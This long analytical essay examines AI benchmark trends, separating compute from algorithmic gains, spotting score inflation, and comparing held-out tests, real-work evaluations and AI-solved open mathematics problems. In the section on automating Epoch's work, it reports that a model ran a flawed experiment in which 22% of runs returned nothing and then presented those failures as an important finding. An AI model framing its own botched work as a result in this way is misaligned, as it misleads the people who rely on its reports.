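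The real world is probably somewhere in between, and even weak transfer can add up. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20 skills, and training on each one adds 1 point to that skill and 0.05 points to every other skill. Each trained skill gains 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95 points. A skill that nobody trains gains 20 × 0.05, or 1 point, about half as much. With 200 trained skills, the gains are 10.95 and 10 points, so the untrained skill improves 91% as much as the trained ones. Training on enough separate skills can therefore produce something that looks very much like a general ability.

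The arithmetic is optimistic because it assumes the small gains add up without overlapping. Much of what a model learns from its hundredth kind of office task may repeat what it learned from the first ninety-nine. Tasks also differ in how closely they resemble the training tasks. A model working in a rare programming language can draw on hundreds of coding tasks, but it may have little relevant training to draw on for a task that depends on judgment and has no clear right answer.

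Transfer also makes it harder to keep a model from learning dangerous skills, because a model can learn a skill without being trained on it directly. Moonshot left material on hacking out of training, but the released model still solved 81% of the tasks.

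## What drives the trend, and how far it can be extended

How long scores will keep rising depends on what has been pushing them up. Researchers usually divide the causes into compute and algorithms. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and it requires chips, electricity and money. "Algorithms" loosely covers everything that lets developers get more from the same compute, including better training data. Gains from the two could end at different times, so forecasters want to know how much each has contributed.

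### Dividing progress between compute and algorithms

Ho and colleagues start from the formula

C = k log F + b

C is a model's capability on their original scale, where GPT-5 has 2.65. F is the number of arithmetic operations in its training, k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b stands for everything else. When b rises by Δb, the compute needed to reach the same C is divided by e^(Δb/k). In their main estimate, k is 0.168 and b rises by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Developers therefore need e^1.77, or about 6, times less compute each year to reach a given capability.

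The answer is very sensitive to k because k appears in an exponent. Ho and colleagues estimated it within families of models, such as the LLaMA models that Meta released in several sizes. Models in a family share their data and algorithms, so the larger ones are better mainly because of compute. Fitting one line through all models would use far more data, but it would overestimate k because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. For example, suppose a model released a year after another uses four times the compute and is 0.5 units more capable, with half of that gain due to better algorithms. A line through the two models gives a k of 0.36, when the true value is 0.18. The bias is smaller in real data because developers release models of many sizes at about the same time.

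The table shows what each choice of k implies. The last column repeats the calculation for the models with the best algorithms at any given time (the highest b), whether or not they were the most capable.

| Where k comes from | k | Yearly rise in b, most capable models | Yearly saving in compute, most capable models | Yearly saving in compute, best algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 8× |
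| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 4× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 30× |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6× | 9× |
| All models | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7× | 3.5× |

Ho and colleagues' main estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 50. They also tried two other methods. A regression of capability on compute and release date gave a yearly factor of about 20. Direct comparisons with later models that reached the same capability using less compute gave factors between 2 and 400, depending on the level of capability, with a median of about 10. Such comparisons are fragile because they can extrapolate a yearly rate from models released close together. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over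 twelve months, that would be a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

The split between compute and everything else varies across the rows of the table, but the total hardly changes. Every row is fitted to data in which training compute grows about 4.5 times a year, so its logarithm rises by 1.5. With a k of 0.22, compute adds 0.33 units a year and everything else adds 0.21, for a total of 0.54. With a k of 0.12, compute adds 0.18 and everything else adds 0.40, for a total of 0.58. The totals must be close because b is defined as whatever compute does not explain. As with the three imaginary tanks that cooled at the same rate, the records determine only the combined rate.

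Ho and colleagues themselves warn that compute and algorithms have grown together so closely that it is hard to attribute progress to either, and they used model families to get around this problem. I would trust the family method most in principle, but it relies on three families of four models each, all from one company. They also can't explain why LLaMA 3.1 gives such a low k.

### When developers choose compute by its expected results

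A further problem would remain even if every model came out on the same day. Developers don't hand out compute at random. They decide how much to spend on a model partly by how good they expect it to be. A line through many models then has the slope

slope = k + cov(log F, b)/var(log F)

where the last term measures how far compute and the quality of the algorithms go together. If the term isn't zero, the slope is not k.

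The correlation between compute and algorithm quality could be positive or negative. A company might try several training methods on small models and save its largest budget for the most promising one. Better algorithms then get more compute, which makes compute look more powerful than it is. Another company might keep adding compute until each model is good enough to release, so its weakest methods get the most. Suppose k, the capability gained per unit increase in the natural log of compute, is 0.17, and one method is 0.17 units worse than another. The company has to spend 2.7 times as much compute on the worse method to reach the same capability. Both models end up with the same score, so an analyst would find a slope of zero and wrongly conclude that compute does nothing, when the company had used it to offset the weaker method.

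The problem is mostly absent within a model family because b is about the same for every model in it, but some of the problem may remain. If a company cancels its largest model when early results disappoint, it will publish only the families in which more compute improved results, and the published k will be too high.

### What other attribution studies find

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studies 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It attributes differences in their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, to training compute, release period, developer, and a remainder specific to each model. A model scoring 50% would score about 69% with ten times as much training compute. Algorithmic progress shared by the whole field between the first and last of three release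 periods was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or roughly 3.5-fold a year.

They conclude that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, because the best model's compute grew almost 5,000-fold in their data, which on a logarithmic scale far outweighs a factor of 7.5. But this estimate depends heavily on which models they compare. They start with Llama 2 70B from July 2023, although GPT-4 had come out four months earlier and scores 126 on Epoch AI's index, against 114 for the Llama model. They end with GPT-4.5, which scores 138, although the reasoning model o1 was already out and scores 143. So the comparison runs from a model behind the frontier to one that used a lot of compute for what it achieved. Starting from GPT-4 would presumably have shown much less growth in compute and attributed a smaller share of performance to it.

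*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates algorithmic progress from the price of running a model. It uses open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep their prices close to costs. The price of reaching a given score with these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 4.7-fold a year on a mock mathematics competition. Hardware gets about 30% cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of 1.4 and leaves a factor of about 3 for algorithmic progress.

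Two estimates near 3 and one at 6 are weak evidence of a rough consensus. Mertens and colleagues compared models across the whole field, so developers' habits could bias their figure, and Gundlach and colleagues measured savings in answering questions rather than in training. The estimates also share a weakness that changing k would not fix. They count anything that raises a score without extra compute as algorithmic progress, including benchmark-adjacent training. For example, they would count the MMLU lead that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues nearly erased by giving every model the same practice.

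Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics. When they repeated their analysis on a set of difficult competition problems, their estimate of shared algorithmic progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold. Differences between models from the same developer also grew. A model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th on MMLU-Pro, and 186 times as efficiently in mathematics.

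### How much effort the trend takes

If scores alone aren't enough to separate the causes, it helps to look at what developers spend, although outsiders can see some kinds of effort much better than others.

| Kind of effort | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|
| Training compute | Estimates for some models, often from their size and the amount of training text |
| Spending on data and practice tasks | Press reports and outside estimates, which differ widely |
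| Computation per answer | The amount of text models generate in independent tests |
| Price of reaching a fixed score | That amount multiplied by published prices |

The last two are public in principle but take work to collect. Gundlach and colleagues had to reconstruct old prices from archived web pages, and they ask evaluators to publish cost data along with scores. The first two matter more for the argument about hidden causes, and developers mostly keep them private.

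The cost of reaching a given benchmark score is falling, while the cost of running the record-holding model is rising. Roodman (2026) reports in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks. Tabarrok (2026) gives an example in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, where the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in mid-2026. Gundlach and colleagues found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, but they also found that the cost of running the record-holding model rose by 3- to 18-fold a year. Each record takes much more computation than the last.

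Both trends appeared in OpenAI's recent models within a few months. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points higher than its predecessor on the company's index and cost about 60% more to run. By November, the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

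Gundlach and colleagues' main estimate is that about half of the rise in GPQA Diamond scores comes from spending more on each answer. They measured progress in log-odds, the scale on which the S-curve becomes a straight line. Among models that offered the best score for their price when they came out, scores rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 a year at constant cost. The effect was much smaller for SWE-bench Verified and the mathematics competition. However, when they looked only at the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, adjusting for cost made no difference. Seven models are too few to separate the effect of cost from that of release date when both tend to increase together, so I wouldn't rely on either figure.

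Rising effort behind a steady trend doesn't necessarily mean that research is failing. In the formula above, capability depends on the logarithm of compute, so equal steps in capability always require equal multiples of compute. Under the main estimate, compute has to grow 4.5-fold every year to add 0.25 units a year, even if research is going as well as ever. The warning sign would be a yearly multiple that keeps getting larger. If the yearly rise in b halved to 0.15 units, for example, a developer would have to increase its compute 11-fold a year to keep the total at 0.55. The growth rate of effort is therefore a better measure to chart than its level.

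Computing capacity shows no such warning sign at the moment. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Meanwhile, the ECI's growth rose from 6 points a year to 14. We would see the opposite if companies were using ever more compute to make up for failing research. The pattern also fits poorly with the idea that compute explains nearly everything at the frontier. The evidence is weak on both counts, because much of that capacity serves customers, and a single training run can grow faster than the total. Spending on targeted training could also have risen sharply without appearing in these figures.

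### Extending the line

Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models was rising by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending the trend from October 2025, they projected a capability of about 4.4 units by October 2028. They called the forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend, and said that a slowdown in compute or AI systems that speed up AI research could change the trend.

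To compare this forecast with current scores, we have to convert it to the public index's scale. GPT-5 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 0.84 units apart on the old scale and 20 points apart on the new one, so one unit equals about 24 points. The forecast then becomes roughly 192 for October 2028, with growth of about 13 points a year. If that growth is linear, the forecast implies a score of about 167 in November 2026. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2, released that month, scored 174. One year into the three-year forecast, the frontier is therefore about six months ahead of it.

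Epoch AI has since fitted a newer line to record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026. It gives 168 for mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1, so Fable 5.2 is at the upper edge. Fable 5.2 could be the start of another acceleration or just one unusually good model. The scores also move by a few points. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166, and the November newsletter gives it 169, a difference equal to about eleven weeks of progress. Epoch AI has also changed its statistical method, and *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) describes another source of variation. A perfect score would mean infinite capability on the S-curve, so it has to be replaced with a slightly lower number, and the choice of number affects the results.

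One year of accurate predictions is a weak test, and an earlier trend line did far worse. Epoch AI's trend for models without reasoning rises by 6.4 points a year and reaches about 146 when extended to November 2026. The record is 28 points higher, a gain that would have taken more than four more years at the old pace. The gap would have been hard to predict from scores before September 2024.

Still, there is a good case for extrapolating. It doesn't require a theory of what causes progress, which is an advantage because the attribution studies show how bad our theories are. It can even work better when developers compensate for setbacks. Someone who knows that a central bank is competent can forecast 2% inflation without knowing anything about oil, and will usually beat a forecaster who follows oil prices closely but ignores the bank. Similarly, a forecaster who heard in 2023 that growth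 in computing capacity was about to fall by more than half might have predicted a slowdown, and would have been less accurate than someone who just extended the trend line.

All of this depends on developers continuing to behave as they have. A new strategy can change the slope, as reasoning models did in 2024. Lucas made a similar argument about economic policy. A forecaster who has only the trend line also won't know that a source of improvement has reached its limit until afterwards. Suppose the largest training run uses 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, its compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and total capacity grows 2.5-fold. Its share then grows 1.8-fold a year, and after about five years it would need all the capacity there is. Growth would have to slow well before then, but until it did, the scores would follow the same line as if there were no limit.

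The disagreement about k starts to matter here. The next table shows how many units a year capability would rise if training compute grew more slowly, based on estimates by Ho and colleagues.

| Yearly growth in training compute | k from all models (0.22) | Average of families (0.168) | k from LLaMA 3.1 (0.12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
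| None | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

In the top row, it hardly matters which estimate is right. But if compute stopped growing, progress would slow by more than 60% according to one estimate and about 30% according to the other. We can't tell from past scores which estimate is right, because they all come from years when compute was growing fast. Even the bottom row may be too optimistic, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so b would probably rise more slowly too.

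A forecaster therefore does better to make a conditional forecast than to extend a single trend line. If compute and strategy continue as they are, the forecast is about 13 or 14 points a year on the ECI. The range should be wide if either changes, because we can infer little from the trend about its causes.

### Skills that nobody measures

Even if the trend continues, it is poor evidence about skills that have no benchmark. A benchmark gives developers quick, comparable feedback, so the skill it measures becomes a target and improves faster than it otherwise would. Skills that get benchmarks also tend to be easy to grade, which makes them easy to train on. The scores can therefore be accurate and still come from skills that improve unusually fast.

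Building more benchmarks doesn't remove this bias. For example, measured skills might improve by 10 points a year and unmeasured ones by 4. Each year, researchers build a good benchmark for one neglected skill, developers start working on that skill, and soon it improves by 10 points a year too. Every published trend would then show 10 points a year. The skills still improving by 4 would have no published trend, so their rate couldn't be learned from the existing charts.

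Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. This fits the argument, but the test measured how well models perform, and the argument is about how quickly they improve. Models could be well short of the standard and closing the gap quickly. Finding out would require giving the same tasks to older models too, before any developer had trained towards them.

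Neglected skills may also improve, because training on measured skills carries over to some others and customers complain about weaknesses that no benchmark covers. Once a skill does get a benchmark, progress can be very fast, as it was on SWE-Bench Pro, even allowing for that benchmark's broken tasks. So a skill may have barely improved for years just because nobody has found a cheap and reliable way to grade it, and not because it is hard for AI. Finding one could take a long time for a skill such as choosing which research question to work on, where the results may take years to come in, and the slope of the ECI doesn't indicate how long.

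## What tests outside the developers' reach show

Most of the scores behind these trends come from benchmarks that developers knew about while building their models. A held-out test uses tasks that developers could not see or train towards before they finished the model. Comparing a model's scores on the two kinds of test can reveal score inflation. Few tests fully meet this definition of held-out, and those that do rarely meet it for long.

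### What puts a test out of reach

The most common protection is to keep the tasks secret, because models can't have memorised the answers to tasks their developers have never seen. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces programming contests but none of ten recent ones. Twenty problems is a small sample, but luck is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

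Keeping a benchmark's tasks secret doesn't prevent a developer from training on the same type of task. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* ranks models on a hidden set of office-automation tasks, but Zapier also publishes 600 tasks and suggests using partial scores on them as a reward in reinforcement learning. A developer that trained this way might score well on the hidden tasks without improving at other office work, just as Olmo 3 got better at MuSR's short stories but not at detective puzzles.

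A test offers more protection if nobody has trained for its type of task. It offers the most if the developer finished the model before anyone wrote the test, because that rules out every kind of preparation. The developer also mustn't use the scores to choose between versions. A company that submits ten versions to a secret test and releases the one that scores best is still optimizing for the test, even though it has never seen a task.

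By these standards, a newly written test of an unfamiliar kind is the most independent and a long-running private test the least.

| Kind of test | Are the tasks secret? | Is the type hard to train for? | Was the model finished first? | How the test loses its independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New test of an unfamiliar kind | Yes | Yes, at first | Yes, for existing models | Developers build or buy similar tasks for their next models |
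| Recent real work, judged by people who know the job | Usually | Partly, because jobs are varied | Sometimes | Developers turn the same jobs into training tasks |
| Private test that runs for years | Mostly | No | Not for newer models | Tasks leak, and developers learn what the test rewards |

Private tests can leak through ordinary use, because an evaluator testing a closed model has to send the questions to the company's servers, where the company could store them. Truong and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, the US college entrance exam, because human test-takers can't remember and pass on many questions. The US standards institute NIST keeps the images in its face-recognition test secret, often even after the test is over. NIST can keep them secret because companies give it their software to run, which the developer of a leading AI model would probably be reluctant to do.

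Funding is another problem, because good private tests are expensive and AI companies have the most reason to pay for them. Epoch AI developed FrontierMath in collaboration with OpenAI, which has had access to many of its problems. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to find faulty tasks. Truong and colleagues therefore propose keeping the questions and answers private while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does.

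In an economic model by Ederer and colleagues, the person setting a test announces two possible scoring rules and picks one at random. Under some conditions, this makes a cautious test-taker spread effort over all the measured skills. An AI index might have a similar effect if nobody knew in advance which benchmarks would count.

A new kind of test is most useful in its first few months. Developers need time to respond, so the first scores show what models can do without targeted training. Harris's index similarly relies on the period before a controller takes effect.

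A sequel to a well-known video game comes close to such a test. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a nearly ten-year-old strategy game, to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty. Their training data includes a lot of information about the game, so Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen of Epoch AI also tested models on its 2026 sequel. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games in the original and 35% in the sequel.

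The sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's. The best human players win an estimated 95% of games there, compared with 85% in the original. On the S-curve behind the ECI, an equally large step would raise Astra's win rate from 17% in the original to about 41% in the sequel. Astra actually won 35%, so knowing the old game may have helped it a little there, but that can't explain most of its skill. The human figures are estimates, and errors in them could also account for the gap.

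### Benchmarks that developers report and those they don't

In the check that found no significant evidence of gaming, Ho and colleagues tried to separate benchmarks that developers optimize for from those they don't. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, so that the two groups would be about equally hard. Nine of these, including SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, had scores published by at least one of eight large developers. The researchers compared them with the ten unreported benchmarks that had the most data.

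Capability estimates from two groups of benchmarks have no common scale unless one benchmark is in both groups to link them. Ho and colleagues repeated the calculation with different benchmarks as the link and averaged the results. Models came out 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, or about 3 points on the public ECI. At the paper's main rate of 0.55 units a year, that is 2.6 months of progress. Ho and colleagues give the difference as a sixth of a year, or two months, which would fit the faster rate of 0.69 units a year that they find after early 2024.

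To see whether chance could produce such a gap, they randomly divided the benchmarks into two groups 100 times for each link. The p-value is the share of these random divisions that gave a gap at least as large as the real one. It averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.1 to 0.37, depending on the link.

This doesn't rule out gaming, because 19 benchmarks are too few to detect a moderate amount of it. The average p-value implies that random divisions produce gaps with a standard deviation of roughly 0.10 to 0.16 units. The real gap would have been statistically significant only if it had reached about 0.19 to 0.26 units, or four to six months of progress.

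The way the researchers sorted the benchmarks also hides some of the effect. FrontierMath, for example, counts as reported even though its problems are private. GSO-Bench, which tests whether models can make software run faster, counts as unreported, although general training on coding tasks probably raises scores on it. If developers target 70% of the reported benchmarks and 30% of the unreported ones, the comparison shows only 40% of the inflation. A gap of 0.12 units would then mean inflation of 0.30 units, or six and a half months, on each benchmark they target.

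Inflation that affects both groups equally would not show up. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, also funded the paper, and two of its employees co-wrote it. The result is still informative because, if the sorting is roughly right, a full year's worth of inflation on the reported benchmarks alone would probably have been visible.

### Open and closed models on private tests

A 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models found stronger signs of inflation. It measured how long open models took to catch up on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. The researchers set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and counted the time from when the first closed model passed a threshold to when the first open model did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a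 gap of 4.3 months on each.

On public benchmarks, the latest open models were 4 to 6 months behind. On private ones, they were 8 to 10 months behind.

The most obvious explanation is that developers of open models prepare more for public benchmarks. However, the comparison shows only how much more inflated open models' scores are than closed models'. Suppose open models are really 9 months behind. If their public scores are 4 months ahead of their capability and closed models' scores aren't inflated, the gap on public benchmarks is 5 months. The gap is also 5 months if open models' scores are 10 months ahead of their capability and closed models' are 6 months ahead. Inflation that both groups share cancels out, as the effect of national interest rates did in the comparison between US states.

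Other differences between the private and public benchmarks could affect the gap between open and closed models. All three benchmarks that the researchers classed as tests of reasoning are private, so open models may score lower on private tests because they are worse at reasoning. Some of the private benchmarks aren't fully private, and the clearest leaks help closed models, as with OpenAI's access to FrontierMath, which would make the gap on private tests look too large. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, and a badly configured server can lower a model's score.

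The difference of about four months between private and public benchmarks is a rough estimate. Few benchmarks had results for every important model, so an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made most of the judgments about whether a missing model would have passed a threshold sooner. The researchers overruled it in some cases. The roughly 110 measured gaps also aren't independent, because one strong release can pass many thresholds at once.

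On Epoch AI's ECI, which combines public and private benchmarks, the best open models have been an average of four months and 8 points behind since January 2026. At the index's usual rate of 14 points a year, an 8-point gain would take nearly seven months. The size of the gap therefore depends on whether we measure it in months or points, even on a single index.

These findings are compatible with those of Ho and colleagues, who averaged over all models. If a third of the models in their data were open, and only those had inflated scores, by four months each, the average inflation would be 1.3 months, or about 0.06 units, which is far too little for their test to detect. The two analyses also sort benchmarks differently, since FrontierMath is private but developers report their scores on it. Moderate inflation at some companies and little at others would fit both results.

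### Judging the work itself

Real work is harder to prepare for than a benchmark because it is varied and people can judge it without reducing it to a test that a computer can run. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt with no human help.

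Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65% of the criteria for human work. Epoch AI would have rejected all of the models' work or sent it back for revision. In one task, Astra planned and ran a small experiment on other AI models but gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities.

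In Hong's November test, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were nearly equal on the ECI. Their ECI scores would therefore have been little help to anyone choosing between them for this work. If the October and November tests are comparable, OpenAI's newer model had not improved at this work, while Anthropic's had gained 17 points.

The gap may be partly luck, because the test has only 11 tasks. Suppose the difference between the two models' scores on a single task has a standard deviation of 30 points. The average difference over 11 tasks then has a standard error of 9 points, so a gap of 17 is just under two standard errors. Another test of professional work ranked the models differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law,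 although they considered it bad at software engineering. A few tasks can't settle which model is better at real work, because real work is too varied.

Progress on Epoch AI's test is also easy to underestimate. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once models can do them holds down the average score, which could stay at 65% for years while AI takes over one task after another.

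METR used a similar approach to check SWE-bench Verified. It asked maintainers of open-source projects, who decide which changes to accept, to review AI-written code that had passed the benchmark's tests. They would have rejected about half of it, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. They also had no chance to revise their code in response to the maintainers' comments, as human programmers usually do. Even so, code can pass sound tests and still not be good enough for maintainers to accept.

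Low scores on real work can rise quickly. The Remote Labor Index has 240 freelance projects in areas such as architecture and video animation, and human judges compare each AI result with a paid professional's. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the share of projects on which the best AI did at least as well as the professional rose from 2.5% to 15.8%. The Decoder, in *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gives the newer figure as 16.1% and reports that the rise took eight months. Some of the gain came from better software tools for the newer models.

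Much of a sixfold rise could come from strict scoring, which counts a project only if the model meets every criterion. If a project has ten separate criteria and a model meets each of them 69% of the time, it meets all ten in 0.69¹⁰, or about 2.4%, of projects. If it meets each criterion 83% of the time, the share rises to 15.5%. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks, Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. The 3% alone doesn't show whether such a model is close to doing many of these tasks well or still far from it.

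Tests based on real work also leave out much of what a job involves. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three such tests, including the Remote Labor Index. They expect AI systems to become more useful as scores rise, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. An employee often has to work out what the task is, or find out that a colleague has already done it. Well-defined tasks are also the easiest to turn into training material, and AI companies already buy simulated workplaces for training. As these tests become more important to customers, developers will have more reason to train for them.

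### Problems without an answer key

Developers cannot train a model to memorise the answer to an open mathematics problem, because nobody knows it. AI models have nearly run out of hard problems with known answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. But in 2026, AI models also solved problems that had been open for decades.

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao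 noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute force.

A new mathematical proof is strong evidence of a model's real ability. The model can't have copied a proof that didn't exist, and hard training by the developer doesn't make the proof less correct. Mathematicians can check it, often with software that verifies every step. The causes of score inflation described earlier, such as leaked answers and faulty tests, hardly apply.

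*Ideas* can still leak. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster believes OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the model still wrote a correct proof, but it had help finding a promising approach, which is one of the hardest parts.

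The same article reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. If all of them worked the whole time, that is about 100 years of work for a single agent. The achievement therefore shows what a company can do with a strong model and a lot of computation, which may be much more than an ordinary user can get from that model.

Famous solutions are also a selected sample, since companies can choose which problems to attempt and needn't announce their failures. A list of attempts is more informative. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Few human mathematicians could make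 progress on 372 open problems in a lifetime, but that is only about 9% of the problems the model was given, even counting partial progress as success.

Even problems without an answer key can become targets. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want.

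This is close to the causal variant of Goodhart's law. Mathematicians who solved a famous problem usually had to develop new ideas that helped with other problems, so a solution was a good sign of deeper understanding. It is a less reliable sign if a company can get it through an enormous search, or with a proof that nobody can learn much from. The proofs are still correct, and some may contain ideas that mathematicians will use for years. But counting solved problems is a poor way to measure how much AI has added to mathematical understanding.

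Solving a problem is also weak evidence that a model's abilities are broad. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can check a formal proof. It can't check in the same way whether a research question is good or a chart is clear. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the ECI, as Lee reports, but met only 65% of the criteria for Epoch AI's everyday work.

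Testing many ordinary tasks gives better evidence of breadth. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17,000 evaluations of AI work on over 3,000 tasks from a US government list of occupations. The evaluators were people who do those jobs. The study found high and rapidly improving performance across a wide range of tasks, and little sign of sudden jumps on just a few. Developers are unlikely to have trained separately for every one of those tasks, so some of the improvement is probably general. But all the tasks can be done in text, so they may miss difficulties that models had at Epoch AI, where the models also had to gather context, use tools and judge what a good result looks like.
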